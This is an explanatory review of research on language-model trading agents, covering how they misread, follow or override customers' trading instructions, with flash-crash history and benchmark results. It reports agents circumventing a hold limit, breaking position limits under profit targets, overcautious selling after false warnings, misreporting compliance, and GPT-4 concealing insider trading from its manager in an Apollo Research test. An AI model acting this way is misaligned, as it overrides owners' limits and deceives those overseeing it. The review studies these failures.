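Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared public ledger, on which people trade by calling small programs known as smart contracts. To swap one token for another, a user has to name the right contract and function and supply every input in the right format. In *INTENT2TX*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could do this from a plain-English request. They collected 29,921 real transactions and another 1,575 sequences of transactions, made between March 2025 and January 2026, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write the request each user might have made. They then tested 16 models on samples of these, giving each model an address book of common contracts.

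The researchers scored the answers in two ways. One was a strict comparison with the original transaction. For the other, they ran the model's transaction on a copy of the blockchain as it stood just before the original, and checked whether account balances changed by the same amounts, to within 1%. These are the best results for single transactions:

| What the model received | Best strict match | Best match on balances |
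|---|---|---|
| The request and the address book | 6% | 61.6% |
| The same, plus three similar past transactions | 42% | 70.6% |

The strict score is so low partly because it requires details that the user never gave. In one example, the correct answer includes an expiry time, exact to the second, that was not in the request. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 was asked to send 15,107,747.49 tokens and left off the last 0.49, a difference few customers would notice.

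Other errors were more serious. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, was asked to sell a token for ether, Ethereum's own currency, but chose the function that sells ether for tokens. It also wrote a decimal where the contract accepts only whole numbers, so the transaction would have failed before the wrong trade could go through.

Silent errors occurred here as well. Without the past examples, 61.8% of GPT-5.2's transactions ran but only 54.1% changed the balances correctly, so about one in eight that ran did not do what the user asked. Hua and colleagues summarise a similar result from tests of OQL, a restricted language for describing trades in options (contracts to buy or sell at a set price). Getting the meaning right predicted the quality of a model's strategy better than producing a query that ran.

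The past examples may have helped more than they would in practice, because the researchers matched them partly on the contract and function, which are part of the answer an agent would have to find. Ethereum is also harder than an ordinary brokerage, where the agent fills in far fewer fields and identifies the asset by ticker instead of contract address.

### Executing a large order in pieces

Institutions usually split a large order, known as a parent order, into smaller ones to limit its effect on the price. In *Can Large Language Models Execute Parent Orders?*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could time the smaller orders. Unlike in the other studies, the models had almost nothing to interpret, since each parent order arrived as a form stating whether to buy or sell, the quantity and the time allowed.

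The researchers generated 210 orders for shares on the Shenzhen exchange in April 2026, each for up to 10,000 shares and lasting 10 to 60 minutes, and ran each one eight times on recorded prices. They compared the results with the simplest method, trading equal amounts at regular intervals. With DeepSeek-v4-flash, the average price was 1.02 basis points (hundredths of a percent) better, or about a dollar on a $10,000 order. With GPT-5.4, the gain was half that. Every order was completed in full.

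The models seemed to know the market terms already. When the researchers removed the explanations of these terms from the prompt, DeepSeek's gain fell only from 1.02 to 0.90 basis points.

The design also left little room for a costly mistake. Each minute, the model chose one of five settings, and ordinary code turned that choice into an order between 0.5 and 1.5 times the regular amount. The model could not pick the wrong stock or buy when it should have sold. An agent that interprets a customer's instruction to "cut my risk" does not have these limits unless someone builds them in.

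### Misunderstandings in a live contest

In the Alpha Arena contest, which ended in early November 2025, six models each traded cryptocurrency with $10,000 of real money. They traded perpetual futures, contracts that let a trader bet with borrowed money on whether a price will rise or fall. Every two or three minutes, a harness sent each model the same instructions, current prices and its own account details. *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, by the organiser, Nof1, describes several misunderstandings, mostly during trials before the launch.

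Early prompts listed prices from newest to oldest. Several models read them from oldest to newest, even though the prompt stated the order. A coin that had risen from $100 to $105 would appear to have fallen from $105 to $100, and a model told to follow the trend would bet the wrong way. Nof1 solved the problem by reversing the list.

The prompts also used "free collateral" and "available cash" interchangeably. Before Nof1 defined the terms, models sometimes assumed the right meaning and sometimes couldn't decide what to do.

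Some models had trouble with instructions they had written themselves. A version of Qwen 3 bought at 4,463.70 and planned to take its profit at "+0.5%", but it wrote the target as 4,477.47 instead of about 4,486. When it later detected the mismatch, it held the position instead of taking the profit. The original execution error had made the model's own instruction ambiguous.

In a trial that allowed no more than three "hold" decisions in a row, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote in its reasoning that it couldn't hold a fourth time. It then announced a new trading plan, which satisfied the rule, and resumed holding. Its reasoning shows that it understood the limit, so getting around it was closer to overriding the instruction than misunderstanding it.

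These are one organiser's observations, with no counts of how often each problem occurred, and the models are now a year old. The two prompt problems are more convincing than the rest because each went away when Nof1 changed one thing. The contest's results can't show how much money the models lost by misreading instructions. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports that four of the six models lost money, with ChatGPT down 63%, but poor forecasts or trading fees could have caused those losses even if the models had understood their instructions perfectly.

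### Would the scores hold in a different market?

None of the studies tested whether these error rates change when prices move sharply, as they do in a crash. Only one compared market conditions, and it measured something else.

| Study | Market conditions in the test | Comparison between conditions |
|---|---|---|
| MintEval | Two years of bitcoin prices | None |
| Kang and colleagues | None, since each message had a fixed answer | None |
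| Pan and colleagues | Ethereum just before each original transaction | None |
| Shen and colleagues | Shenzhen shares in April 2026 | Low against high volatility, scored on price |
| Nof1 | Live cryptocurrency prices in late 2025 | None |

Shen and colleagues found that their method beat regular slicing in both groups. This shows that the models timed their trades reasonably well when prices were volatile, but it doesn't measure how well they would have interpreted an English sentence.

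The same faulty code can score differently under different market conditions. If the shares in the 5% example had stayed between $99 and $103 for a month, the faulty program would have made the same trades as the customer's rule and scored a perfect ActionMatch of 1.0. The first sharp fall would have exposed the error. A good score on calm prices may therefore mean only that prices never moved far enough to reveal a fault.

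When an agent rereads its instruction at every check during a crash, its model interprets the words with falling prices in its input, so the crash could change the interpretation as well as expose an old mistake. MintEval tests programs written in advance, which can't reinterpret the instruction, so it could not detect this effect even if the researchers split its two years of prices into calm and volatile periods.

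## How can market stress change what an instruction means?

An instruction can also fail when the model interprets it correctly and the code has no mistakes. People write instructions with ordinary days in mind and rarely say so. In a stressed market, an agent can follow an instruction exactly and still produce a result the customer didn't want.

### The same 5% in calm and volatile markets

Suppose a customer owns 100 shares priced at $100 and types, "Sell if it falls 5% in a day." Traders usually measure daily volatility as the standard deviation of a price's daily percentage changes, which is roughly the size of a typical move. If daily volatility is 1%, a 5% fall is a move of five standard deviations. If volatility rises to 4%, the same fall is only 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25 standard deviations. Under a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the chances are very different:

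| Daily volatility | Size of a 5% fall | Chance of at least that fall on a given day | How often that is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 standard deviations | 0.00003% | Once in about 14,000 years |
| 2% | 2.5 standard deviations | 0.6% | One trading day in 160 |
| 4% | 1.25 standard deviations | 10.6% | About one trading day in ten |

At 1% volatility, the customer's instruction means the agent should sell only in a disaster. If volatility rises to 4%, the same instruction has about a 90% chance of triggering a sale within a month (21 trading days).

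These figures are based on the change from one day's closing price to the next. If the agent monitors the price all day and sells as soon as it touches $95, the chance of a sale at 4% volatility roughly doubles, to one day in five, because the price can fall to $95 and recover before the close.

Real prices make extreme moves far more often than the normal distribution predicts, so its exact numbers are unreliable, especially for calm markets. S&P 500 futures are contracts whose value follows an index of large US companies. In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) put the futures' daily volatility at 1.07% in the month before 6 May 2010. At that level, a normal distribution would produce a 5% one-day fall less than once in 2,000 years. On 6 May the futures fell 5.12% in five minutes.

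The volatility figure depends on how far back one looks. For 22 October 1987, three days after a historic crash, Kyle and Obizhaeva calculate daily volatility of 8.63% from the previous month's prices and 2.71% from the previous year's. The chance of a 5% fall on any given day is 28% using the monthly figure and 3% using the yearly one.

Whether the extra sales are a problem depends on why the customer chose 5%. If they can't afford to lose more than about $500 in a day, 5% of their $10,000 holding is the right trigger at any volatility. If they wanted to sell if something went badly wrong at the company, a 5% fall is good evidence of that in a calm market but almost none in a volatile one. An agent that kept the trigger at five standard deviations would sell only after a 20% fall in the volatile market. That would suit a customer watching for trouble at the company, but a customer trying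 to limit daily losses would lose about $2,000.

Even the customer with the $500 limit may lose more than $500. Suppose the shares close at $100, bad news arrives overnight and they open at $88. No one trades at $95, so a stop order at that price fills at about $88, for a loss of $1,200. If the price recovers to $97 by the afternoon, the customer will have sold near the low. Adding a limit price of $95 would have prevented the sale at $88, but it would have left the customer holding the shares if the price had kept falling to $70.

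### An order that ignored price and time

Trading programs were following instructions literally long before language models could place orders. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Staff from the SEC, which regulates US securities, and the CFTC, which regulates US futures, investigated the crash. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page dates their main findings to 30 September 2010, and *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes those findings at length.

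Markets were already nervous that afternoon, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, S&P 500 futures worth $50 times the index each. The staff report values them at about $4.1 billion, which matches an index near 1,100. *Last week’s flash crash catalyzed by one firm?* (Barr, 2010) cites a Reuters report that the seller was Waddell & Reed. The firm said it was only hedging against falling stock values. Such a hedge gains money when the index falls, offsetting losses on the shares the fund still owns.

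The company used a program designed to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". This instruction is reasonable in ordinary conditions. Heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers, so the program sells more when the market can absorb more.

Kyle and Obizhaeva put normal volume at about 2 million contracts a day. If that volume were spread evenly over the main 405-minute session, 9% of it would be about 440 contracts a minute, and the whole order would have taken nearly three hours. On 6 May, it took about 20 minutes. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before 2:45, or 2,700 a minute, and the other 40,000 between 2:45 and 2:51, or nearly 6,700 a minute.

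It sped up because volume no longer indicated willing buyers. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds, were passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second stretch, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The fund's program counted all of these trades as volume. For example, if each contract the fund sold changed hands five more times within the minute, 1,000 sales would create 6,000 contracts of volume, and the program would sell another 540 in response.

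By 2:45:28, outstanding buy orders totaled fewer than 1,050 E-mini contracts, under 1% of the level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover.

The program followed its settings and gave the fund its hedge, but it sold billions of dollars' worth of contracts during one of the worst stretches in the market's history. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, conclude that such an event can be extremely costly for a large seller who relies on the buyers at a single exchange. A price floor or a minimum duration would have slowed or stopped the selling, though it would also have left the fund partly unhedged while the market fell.

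### How much of the crash did the order cause?

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, objected to the staff report the day after it came out. It pointed out that the order made up 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes, and that the program sold more than half the contracts while prices were rising again.

These figures are compatible with the staff report's. If the program had sold 35,000 contracts by 2:45, 53% of the order came afterwards. A share below 5% also fits a program that aimed for 9% of the previous minute's volume, since it would sell less than 9% of current volume whenever volume was rising. But the program could still have had a large effect with a small share of sales, because much of the other selling was the same contracts changing hands again. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the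 combined net holdings of high-frequency traders and other short-term intermediaries never exceeded 6,000 contracts, so other buyers had to absorb nearly all of the 75,000.

The order's size alone does not explain the crash. Kyle and Obizhaeva's model, fitted to about 400,000 orders for individual stocks, predicts that a sale this large would lower prices by 0.61%, but they fell 5.12%. They suggest that speed made the difference, because two earlier orders of similar size had taken five and six hours, about 15 times as long. If the temporary effect on prices grows in proportion to speed, the predicted fall becomes 15 × 0.61% = 9.2%, which is more than the actual fall.

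In 2015, US authorities accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, or placing orders he intended to cancel. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined the full record of E-mini orders and estimated that a typical batch of Sarao's orders would have moved the price by at most 0.0135 basis points, while the market fell by about 500. Sarao later pleaded guilty to spoofing, but his plea does not show that the spoofing caused the crash. Aldrich and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that it did, and found the staff report's explanation consistent with the data.

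Analysts even disagree about how the fund's program sold. Nanex, a market-data company, argued that the program only posted offers and waited for buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were market orders. They also argue that the crash worsened when traders stopped making the trades that normally keep the prices of linked products together.

In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that "there was no one culprit", and later research mostly supports this. The order was probably an important cause, but only because the market was already short of buyers. CME Group also describes the 9% target, so the instruction itself is not in dispute.

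### What ordinary instructions take for granted

The fund's instruction assumed that volume meant buyers. Customers' instructions to an agent contain similar assumptions:

| Everyday instruction | What it takes for granted | What can happen under stress |
|---|---|---|
| "Sell my Accenture shares at the market price" | Someone will buy at close to the last price (liquidity) | The order fills far below it |
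| "Spread my money over ten stocks so one bad day can't hurt much" | The stocks won't all fall together (stable correlations) | They do |
| "Check with me before any big sale" | The price will wait for an answer (time to ask) | The answer arrives too late |
| "Sell if the fund drops below $110" | The quoted price is the current one (current data) | The agent acts on an old price |

A market order to sell can go through at a tiny fraction of the price from minutes earlier. Aldrich and colleagues report that Accenture's shares traded at $39.98 at 2:46 and at one cent at 2:49. Market makers, firms that stand ready to buy and sell, often kept placeholder bids of one cent that they never expected anyone to use. Once the real bids were gone, market orders went to those placeholders. A customer selling 100 shares at that moment would have received $1 instead of nearly $4,000.

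Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades, many of them for retail customers, were made at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. Exchanges later cancelled these trades, but a customer's sale at half the 2:40 price stood. Regulators have since introduced trading pauses for individual stocks, which make a one-cent sale much less likely. Smaller gaps remain possible, and on 24 August 2015 many exchange-traded funds traded well away from the value of the shares they held.

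Spreading money over several stocks works because their ups and downs partly cancel out. How much they cancel depends on correlation, a measure of how closely two prices move together, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they move in step. For equal amounts in ten stocks with the same volatility σ and the same correlation ρ between every pair, the portfolio's volatility is

σ × √(1/10 + 9/10 × ρ)

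With σ at 2% and ρ at 0.2, this gives 1.06%, or a typical daily move of $106 on $10,000. If a crash raises the correlation to 0.8 and doubles each stock's volatility to 4%, the result is 3.62%, or $362. The agent still holds the ten stocks but has lost most of the protection the customer wanted. Assets that normally move together can also stop doing so. For about three minutes during the 2010 recovery, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 traded at a premium over futures on the same index that reached five index points or more, roughly half a per cent. Someone using one to hedge the other would have found that their prices no longer matched.

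Asking the customer first is little help when the price moves faster than the customer can answer. Accenture's shares were back at $39.51 by 2:50, four minutes after they began to collapse. If an agent had asked at the bottom whether to sell, a reply ten minutes later would have been about a price that was already out of date.

The agent may not know the current price either. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in the same S&P 500 fund were increasingly delayed on 6 May, eventually by 90 seconds. A price that old would have been about 2% too high at the pace of the steepest decline, nearly 5% in three and a half minutes. The researchers could not tell whether the delays helped cause the crash or resulted from it.

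An agent that only checks prices at intervals may miss a crash. If it had checked Accenture's price at 2:46 and again at 2:50, it would have seen a fall of about 1% and done nothing. An agent with the same instruction that checked at 2:49 would have sold.

### Should an agent follow the words or the purpose?

A customer who writes "sell if it falls 5%" doesn't want to sell for a cent a share. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC in 2010, testified that automated systems follow their code regardless of the outcome, and that human involvement would probably have prevented such trades. Unlike those systems, a language model could recognize that a price of one cent makes no sense for a large, healthy company, and few people would object if it held the order back.

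The shares that opened at $88 are a harder case. If the agent obeys and sells, the customer loses $1,200. The agent might instead wait, reasoning that the customer wanted to limit losses and that the price will probably recover. If the price returns to $97, the loss shrinks to $300, but if it falls to $70, the loss grows to $3,000. Waiting reduces the average loss only if the chance of a recovery is more than two in three, since 2/3 × $97 + 1/3 × $70 = $88.

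An agent would rarely have good grounds for such confidence. Kyle and Obizhaeva describe a 22% fall in S&P 500 futures on 22 October 1987 that reversed within minutes, as the 2010 fall did. They also describe January 2008, when European shares fell more than 9% as the French bank Société Générale sold off a rogue trader's positions, and a long recession followed. While prices are still falling, the two cases look much the same. Researchers with a record of every E-mini order from 6 May 2010 still disagree about what caused that day's crash, so an agent with only a price feed and some headlines is unlikely to identify the cause of a fall in time.

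Customers may also have written the rule because they don't trust anyone's judgement in a crash, including their own. People hold on to falling shares in the hope of a recovery, and a fixed selling rule is meant to stop them. If the agent ignores the rule because a recovery seems likely, it is using the reasoning the customer wanted to rule out and making a decision the customer never delegated. A customer may regret a rule that loses them $1,200, but if the agent waits and they lose $3,000 instead, the extra loss comes from a bet they didn't agree to.

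Literal obedience is also easier to check, because anyone can compare the trade with the rule. An agent that acts on a presumed purpose can defend almost any trade afterwards by describing the purpose to fit.

The wording of an instruction never covers everything. The customer said to sell after a 5% fall but didn't say "at any price", so an agent that sells for a cent has also made an assumption, which is that any price was acceptable. The one-cent sale matches every word of the instruction, but it is a misreading because the customer clearly wouldn't have approved the order beforehand. Many customers would accept the sale at $88, so an agent that refused to make it would be substituting its own judgement for theirs.

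The agent should usually follow the words of an instruction, and hold an order back only when no plausible customer could have meant it. It should then tell the customer at once, and it should not invent a different trade to serve the customer's purpose better. Holding back is risky because the price may keep falling, but the customer can reverse that decision if they reply in time, whereas they can't undo a sale that has filled.

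Customers can make the choice easier by giving a reason along with the number. If a customer writes "Sell if it falls 5% in a day, because I can't afford to lose more than about $500," the agent should keep the trigger at 5% when volatility rises. If the reason is instead that such a fall "would mean something is wrong with the company," then a 5% fall on a day when the whole market is down 6% is probably not what the customer was worried about.

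## Do agents follow instructions less faithfully under stress?

In a crash, a model can follow an instruction less reliably even when the instruction's meaning hasn't changed. Suppose an owner has told an agent, "Never put more than 15% of my account in one stock." The market falls 10% in two days, and the agent buys a chipmaker until it makes up 25% of the account. The agent may have broken the limit because unfamiliar prices impaired the model's judgement, because the owner had written that morning that the account had to win back its losses, or because it had only seconds to act and skipped the arithmetic.

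Unfamiliar market data, a demand for performance, and a shortage of time are separate pressures. A crash tends to bring all three at once, so the purchase alone can't show which one caused it. An experiment can apply them one at a time, but the six studies below cover only the first two. In the replayed and simulated markets, prices didn't move until the model answered, and in the live tests the agents made decisions only every four hours or once a day. Time limits matter most when an owner is trying to stop an agent mid-task.

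### Client limits in three past crises

*PORTBENCH* (Zhao, Chen and Su, 2026) ran ten models from Chinese developers, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Max, through replays of the Chinese market shock of 2015–16, the COVID crash of 2020 and the long decline of 2022. It used 2024, when prices rose, as the calm comparison.

The models invested for three imaginary clients. The conservative client allowed at most 40% in stocks and cryptocurrency, wanted at least 40% in bonds and cash, and would tolerate a drawdown of 10%. A drawdown is a fall from a portfolio's highest value to a later low. The other two clients set looser limits. This is how many of the ten models exceeded each client's drawdown limit:

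| Period | Conservative client (10%) | Balanced client (20%) | Aggressive client (35%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2020 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 2022 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every model broke the conservative client's limit in at least one crisis, and none did in the calm year, 2024. But the portfolios were already too risky for this client in 2024, and rising prices hid the risk. Nine of the ten models broke the client's other limits at all 11 monthly decisions that year, by holding too much in stocks and cryptocurrency or too little in bonds and cash. The tenth met both of these limits at two of the 11 decisions.

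The test's design explains part of this. At each decision, the model first judged the market, then marked each investment to buy, sell or hold, and finally set the amounts. Zhao and colleagues put the client's limits in the prompts for the first two steps but not the third. The models therefore set the amounts from a prompt that omitted the 40% cap, which is closer to a lost instruction than a misreading. The client's wishes still had some effect. The models held 17.5 percentage points more in stocks and cryptocurrency for the aggressive client than for the conservative one, although the two caps were 50 points apart.

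A drawdown limit also restricts an outcome, but an agent controls only its trades. Suppose a portfolio has 40% in stocks, 40% in bonds and cash, and 20% in property and commodities, which satisfies the conservative client's other limits. If stocks fall 30%, property and commodities fall 20%, and the rest holds its value, the portfolio loses 12% + 4% = 16%. To keep the loss within 10%, the agent would have had to start with less in stocks or sell on the way down, and the client's limits don't determine which.

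A side test came closer to comparing the models' judgement in calm and stressed markets. The models saw a portfolio's risk figures and had to choose whether to reduce its positions, rebalance them or leave them alone. A fixed rule determined the right answer. The average score for choosing the action was 0.927 in normal periods and 0.884 in crises, and the score for the size of the adjustment fell from 0.917 to 0.857.

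These drops are small, and the market may not have affected the models' judgement. More portfolios break their limits in a crisis, so "leave it alone" was probably the right answer less often, which would make the questions harder.

### Losing money in a falling market

Earlier evidence on how market conditions affect agents came mostly from investment returns. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) tested agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on two decades of data and more than 100 stocks. It found the agents too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones.

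Newer models show a less consistent pattern. PortBench had ten models build portfolios for three clients and compared them with an equal split among all the available investments, using the Sharpe ratio (the return above a safe interest rate, divided by volatility). In 2015–16, 90% of the models' portfolios beat the equal split, compared with 77% in 2020, 50% in 2024 and none in 2022. The equal split did about as badly in 2022 as in 2020, so the difference between those years came from the models' choices. They did much better in the sharp crash and rebound of 2020 than in the slow decline of 2022. Some of the good results may reflect memory, since the models could have seen those years' prices and headlines in training.

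Neither set of returns shows that an agent misread its instructions, since buying too early in a decline is a forecasting error. Good returns don't show that an agent followed its instructions, either. In a live test of five models, DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 5.77% and GPT-5.4 gained 5.74%, but DeepSeek broke a hard rule in 12% of its decision rounds and GPT-5.4 in 32%.

### Rules that depend on the agent's view of the market

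Those two results come from *LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026). For 30 days from 13 April 2026, its agents traded 17 US stocks and six cryptocurrencies at live prices with simulated money. In one version of the test, each agent had limits it could never break and a list of the client's preferences.

Some preferences came with exceptions that depended on market conditions. The client wanted the agent to keep 5% to 15% of the account in cash, and to hold more only if it identified a systemic downturn. The client also wanted the agent to spread any position change larger than 10% of the account over several rounds, except in a flash crash or to catch a very brief pricing opportunity.

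Suppose an agent with these preferences manages $10,000, including $1,000 in cash, and prices fall 4% in a morning. It can raise its cash to $4,000 if it decides that a downturn has begun, but it has to keep its cash at or below $1,500 if it decides that this is an ordinary dip.

| What the agent decides | If a downturn has begun | If it is an ordinary dip |
|---|---|---|
| "This is a downturn", and it raises cash to $4,000 | The client avoids part of the fall | The client misses the recovery on $3,000 |
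| "This is a dip", and it keeps $1,000 in cash | The client takes almost the full loss | The client stays invested, as they wanted |

The agent can end up in the wrong cell in two ways. It may misread the instruction, taking "systemic downturn" to include any bad morning when the client meant something like 2008. Or it may understand the term as the client does but forecast the market badly. Both errors produce the same trades, and the cash preference makes them even harder to tell apart because its wording requires only that the agent identify a downturn. An agent that sees a downturn where there is none follows the wording but defeats its purpose. Declaring a crash also frees the agent from limits on its trading, so a false alarm leads directly to larger and faster trades.

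A client could replace "systemic downturn" with a number, such as a 10% fall in the S&P 500 from its recent high. The agent would then have less to interpret, though a fixed number can become a poor guide when volatility changes.

LiveMACE scored whether agents complied with the rules and how well they explained their compliance, but not whether they correctly identified a downturn. The market also wasn't a severe test, because buying and holding made money over the 30 days.

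The failures it did record were mostly arithmetic errors. Agents met all the hard limits in 61.3% of rounds with Qwen3-Max and up to 88.8% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The limit they broke most often was a 15% cap on any one asset. They usually knew about the cap but applied it wrongly because they made mistakes adding up what they already held, what they were buying and how prices had moved. For example, Qwen3-Max put exactly $1,500 of its $10,000 into ether, which then rose 5.36% and took the holding to 15.69% of the account.

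The same habit would cause more trouble in a crash, even if the model understood the cap just as well. Suppose an agent has $1,500 in a stock that holds its value while the other $8,500 in the account falls 20%, to $6,800. The stock now makes up 18.1% of the account, even though the agent hasn't bought any more of it.

An agent can also be wrong about the balances in its own account. On 19 April, DeepSeek-V3.2 stated that two of its holdings had exceeded the cap, at 15.10% and 15.43%, and sold small amounts of both. A program that checked the account found that neither had, so the model had applied the right rule to the wrong balances.

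### When the agent has a target to meet

A falling market can put an agent under pressure to perform even if its owner's instructions stay the same. Suppose the owner of a $10,000 account has asked for $11,200 by the end of the year, a gain of 12%. If a crash cuts the account to $8,500, the agent needs a gain of 31.8% to reach the same target. A limit on risky holdings that barely affected its chances before the crash now makes the target much harder to reach.

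Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, tested this kind of pressure without a market crash. Their benchmark, EconSafeBench, has 828 cases in which an agent does a job such as managing a portfolio or setting wages, and a rule limits what it may do. The eight models broke the rule in 8.5% to 40.6% of their actions. Only 12% of the cases involved portfolios, and many were about deception, discrimination or privacy, so these are not error rates for trading.

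For each underlying decision, the researchers varied where the pressure came from. In one version the agent had only a target to meet, in another the user asked it to break the rule, and in the third someone else, such as a manager or client, pressed it to. These are the violation rates for five of the models:

| Model | Target only | User asks | Someone else presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 10.1% | 7.7% | 7.8% |
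| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 11.3% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-Max | 17.3% | 32.6% | 23.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.0% | 30.4% | 26.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 29.5% | 43.1% | 48.1% |

For six of the eight models, a request to break the rule led to more violations than a target did. In the portfolio cases with a position limit, however, a target led to more violations than a request. Given only a return target, one model exceeded the limit in 92% of these cases, another in 94%, and two more in over 30%. None of the eight exceeded it when the user explicitly asked them to.

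When a model was given only a target, its score was based on the size of its order, so the score can't be used to distinguish knowingly breaking the limit for profit from failing to check it. The refusals show that the models treated the limit as binding when a request drew attention to it, but with only a target, a model may never have compared its order with the limit.

All three versions also applied some pressure, so they can't show how much a target adds. Ling and colleagues also ran a longer test better suited to this, in which agents worked for 30 periods with a memory of earlier events. The performance target rose gradually in one run and stayed at its starting level in a parallel run. Some agents that complied at first began to break rules as the target rose.

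The parallel run is important because compliance might decline over 30 periods for other reasons, such as a growing memory. The result means that an owner can't use an agent's clean record while it is meeting its target to predict much about what it will do once it falls behind. A crash would plausibly have the same effect by widening the gap between the agent's results and its target, but the researchers changed the target rather than the market.

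An older experiment gives a clearer example of an agent overriding instructions. In 2023 Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had GPT-4 trade for a simulated firm under pressure to make profits. GPT-4 used an insider tip despite having been told that management forbade this, then hid the reason for the trade from its manager.

### Changing the objective

*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and varied the wording of the objective. Each agent started with $100,000 and made three decisions a day for ten simulated days, under one of five sets of trading rules. Its prompt told it to be conservative or aggressive, and to seek good returns within the rules, maximum profit, or profit while avoiding detection. A program checked every order and rejected any that broke a rule or that the account couldn't cover.

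| Model | Orders rejected overall | Told to be aggressive | Told to be conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.9% | 14.6% | 3.2% |
| Claude Fable | 11.5% | 13.7% | 9.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 18.9% | 28.8% | 9.0% |

All three models also had more rejections when asked for maximum profit than when asked for good returns within the rules. Asking them to avoid detection had no consistent effect. Luo and colleagues present these differences as descriptive, because agents given different wording also faced different random prices.

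The averages also count a session with no orders as having no rejections. Astra placed no orders in 42.5% of its sessions, compared with 10.7% for Claude Fable. Without those sessions, Astra's rejection rate would be about 15% and Claude Fable's about 13%, so Astra's apparent lead comes from trading less. Agents told to be aggressive also traded more, which may explain part of their higher rejection rates.

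Every session included a 15% price jump on the fourth day and a 15% fall on the seventh. One set of rules, modelled on mainland China's stock market, forbids trades at a price more than 10% away from the previous close. An agent can break that rule only on a day when the price has moved that far, so violations should rise on those days even if the agent follows instructions as faithfully as before.

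Such a violation can be hard to classify. In an earlier run, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote that the stock had surged 15.4% to $118.10, "far exceeding the 10% daily band", then tried to sell 900 shares at that price and said the order complied with every rule. This looks like an overridden instruction because the model mentioned the band, but its claim to have complied suggests that it may not have applied the band to its own order. The program also rejected the order because the agent had bought 100 of the shares that day and couldn't resell them until the next. The prompt didn't include the number of shares bought that day, so this second violation was a case of missing information.

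### Agents that sound careful

One possible remedy is to tell an agent when it takes too much risk. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, 2026) tested this with five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, trading the S&P 500, bitcoin and ether. A separate risk program could reduce or block their trades. Some agents then received true reports of the program's actions, some received placebo reports, and some received none. In another test, agents received false warnings of severe risk.

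The true reports changed what the models proposed next, improving some models' calibration and other models' returns. But placebo and false reports could also make agents too cautious, without the same benefit to performance. When an agent becomes more careful after an empty warning, it is reacting to the warning rather than to its limits.

Suppose an agent holds 12% of an account in one stock, under a 15% cap, and receives a false warning. It sells more than half the holding and writes that it is respecting the owner's risk limits, though nothing in the instruction called for the sale. If the owner wanted to keep the stock, the agent has followed the instruction less faithfully, even though the smaller position and careful explanation make it appear more faithful.

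Agents can also give plausible reasons for their choices while failing to spread risk. When Xue had GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro divide money among 51 US stocks, they justified their holdings one stock at a time. Some of those stocks tended to move together, and the risk program had to cut the positions. The portfolios in PortBench held 73 investments on average, yet holding equal amounts of the investments within each asset class would have lowered their estimated volatility by 8.5%. An owner who had asked an agent to spread the money around would have less protection than the long list of holdings suggested.

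In one LiveMACE round, by contrast, DeepSeek-V3.2 made several trades that satisfied every rule but never mentioned a rule in its written record. An agent's explanation is therefore a poor substitute for checking the order itself, including when another model does the checking. When Luo and colleagues asked Claude Fable to judge orders that their program had rejected, it approved more of them if it could also read the trader's explanation. Explicitly telling it to check the order reduced this error.

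### Has anyone isolated misreading caused by market stress?

None of these six studies tests whether agents follow instructions less faithfully under stress. Such a test would change only the market and score whether the agent acted on what the owner meant. PortBench changed the market but left the client's limits out of the step that set the amounts. Ling and colleagues kept the decision the same but changed the source or strength of the pressure. Every ReguSim session contained the same two price shocks, so there was no calm session for comparison.

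Xue comes closest to showing that a falling market changes how a model reasons. The study converted agents' written plans into lists of numbers representing their content, and examined 80 points at which losses were approaching their worst. The plans at these points differed from those the same agents wrote in normal periods, and were less varied. But prices were generally already falling by then, and a plan about falling prices will differ from one about rising prices. An agent could also write a very different plan and still understand an instruction such as "never more than 15% in one stock" exactly as before.

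Agents in a controlled test became less compliant as more was demanded of them, and a crash makes an unchanged target harder to reach. This is the best-supported explanation of how a crash could lead an agent to break its instructions. An owner can reduce that pressure by lowering the target after a large loss, or by stating from the start that the limits still apply if the target becomes unreachable. Neither step would help an agent that mistakes an ordinary dip for a downturn.

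## Why can an agent carry on after being told to stop?

An agent may carry on after its owner tells it to stop, even if the model would have obeyed every instruction it read. The owner's original rule may have dropped out of the context window, or the harness may be holding the new message until the agent finishes what it started. The best-known public case probably involved both problems.

### The inbox that was too big

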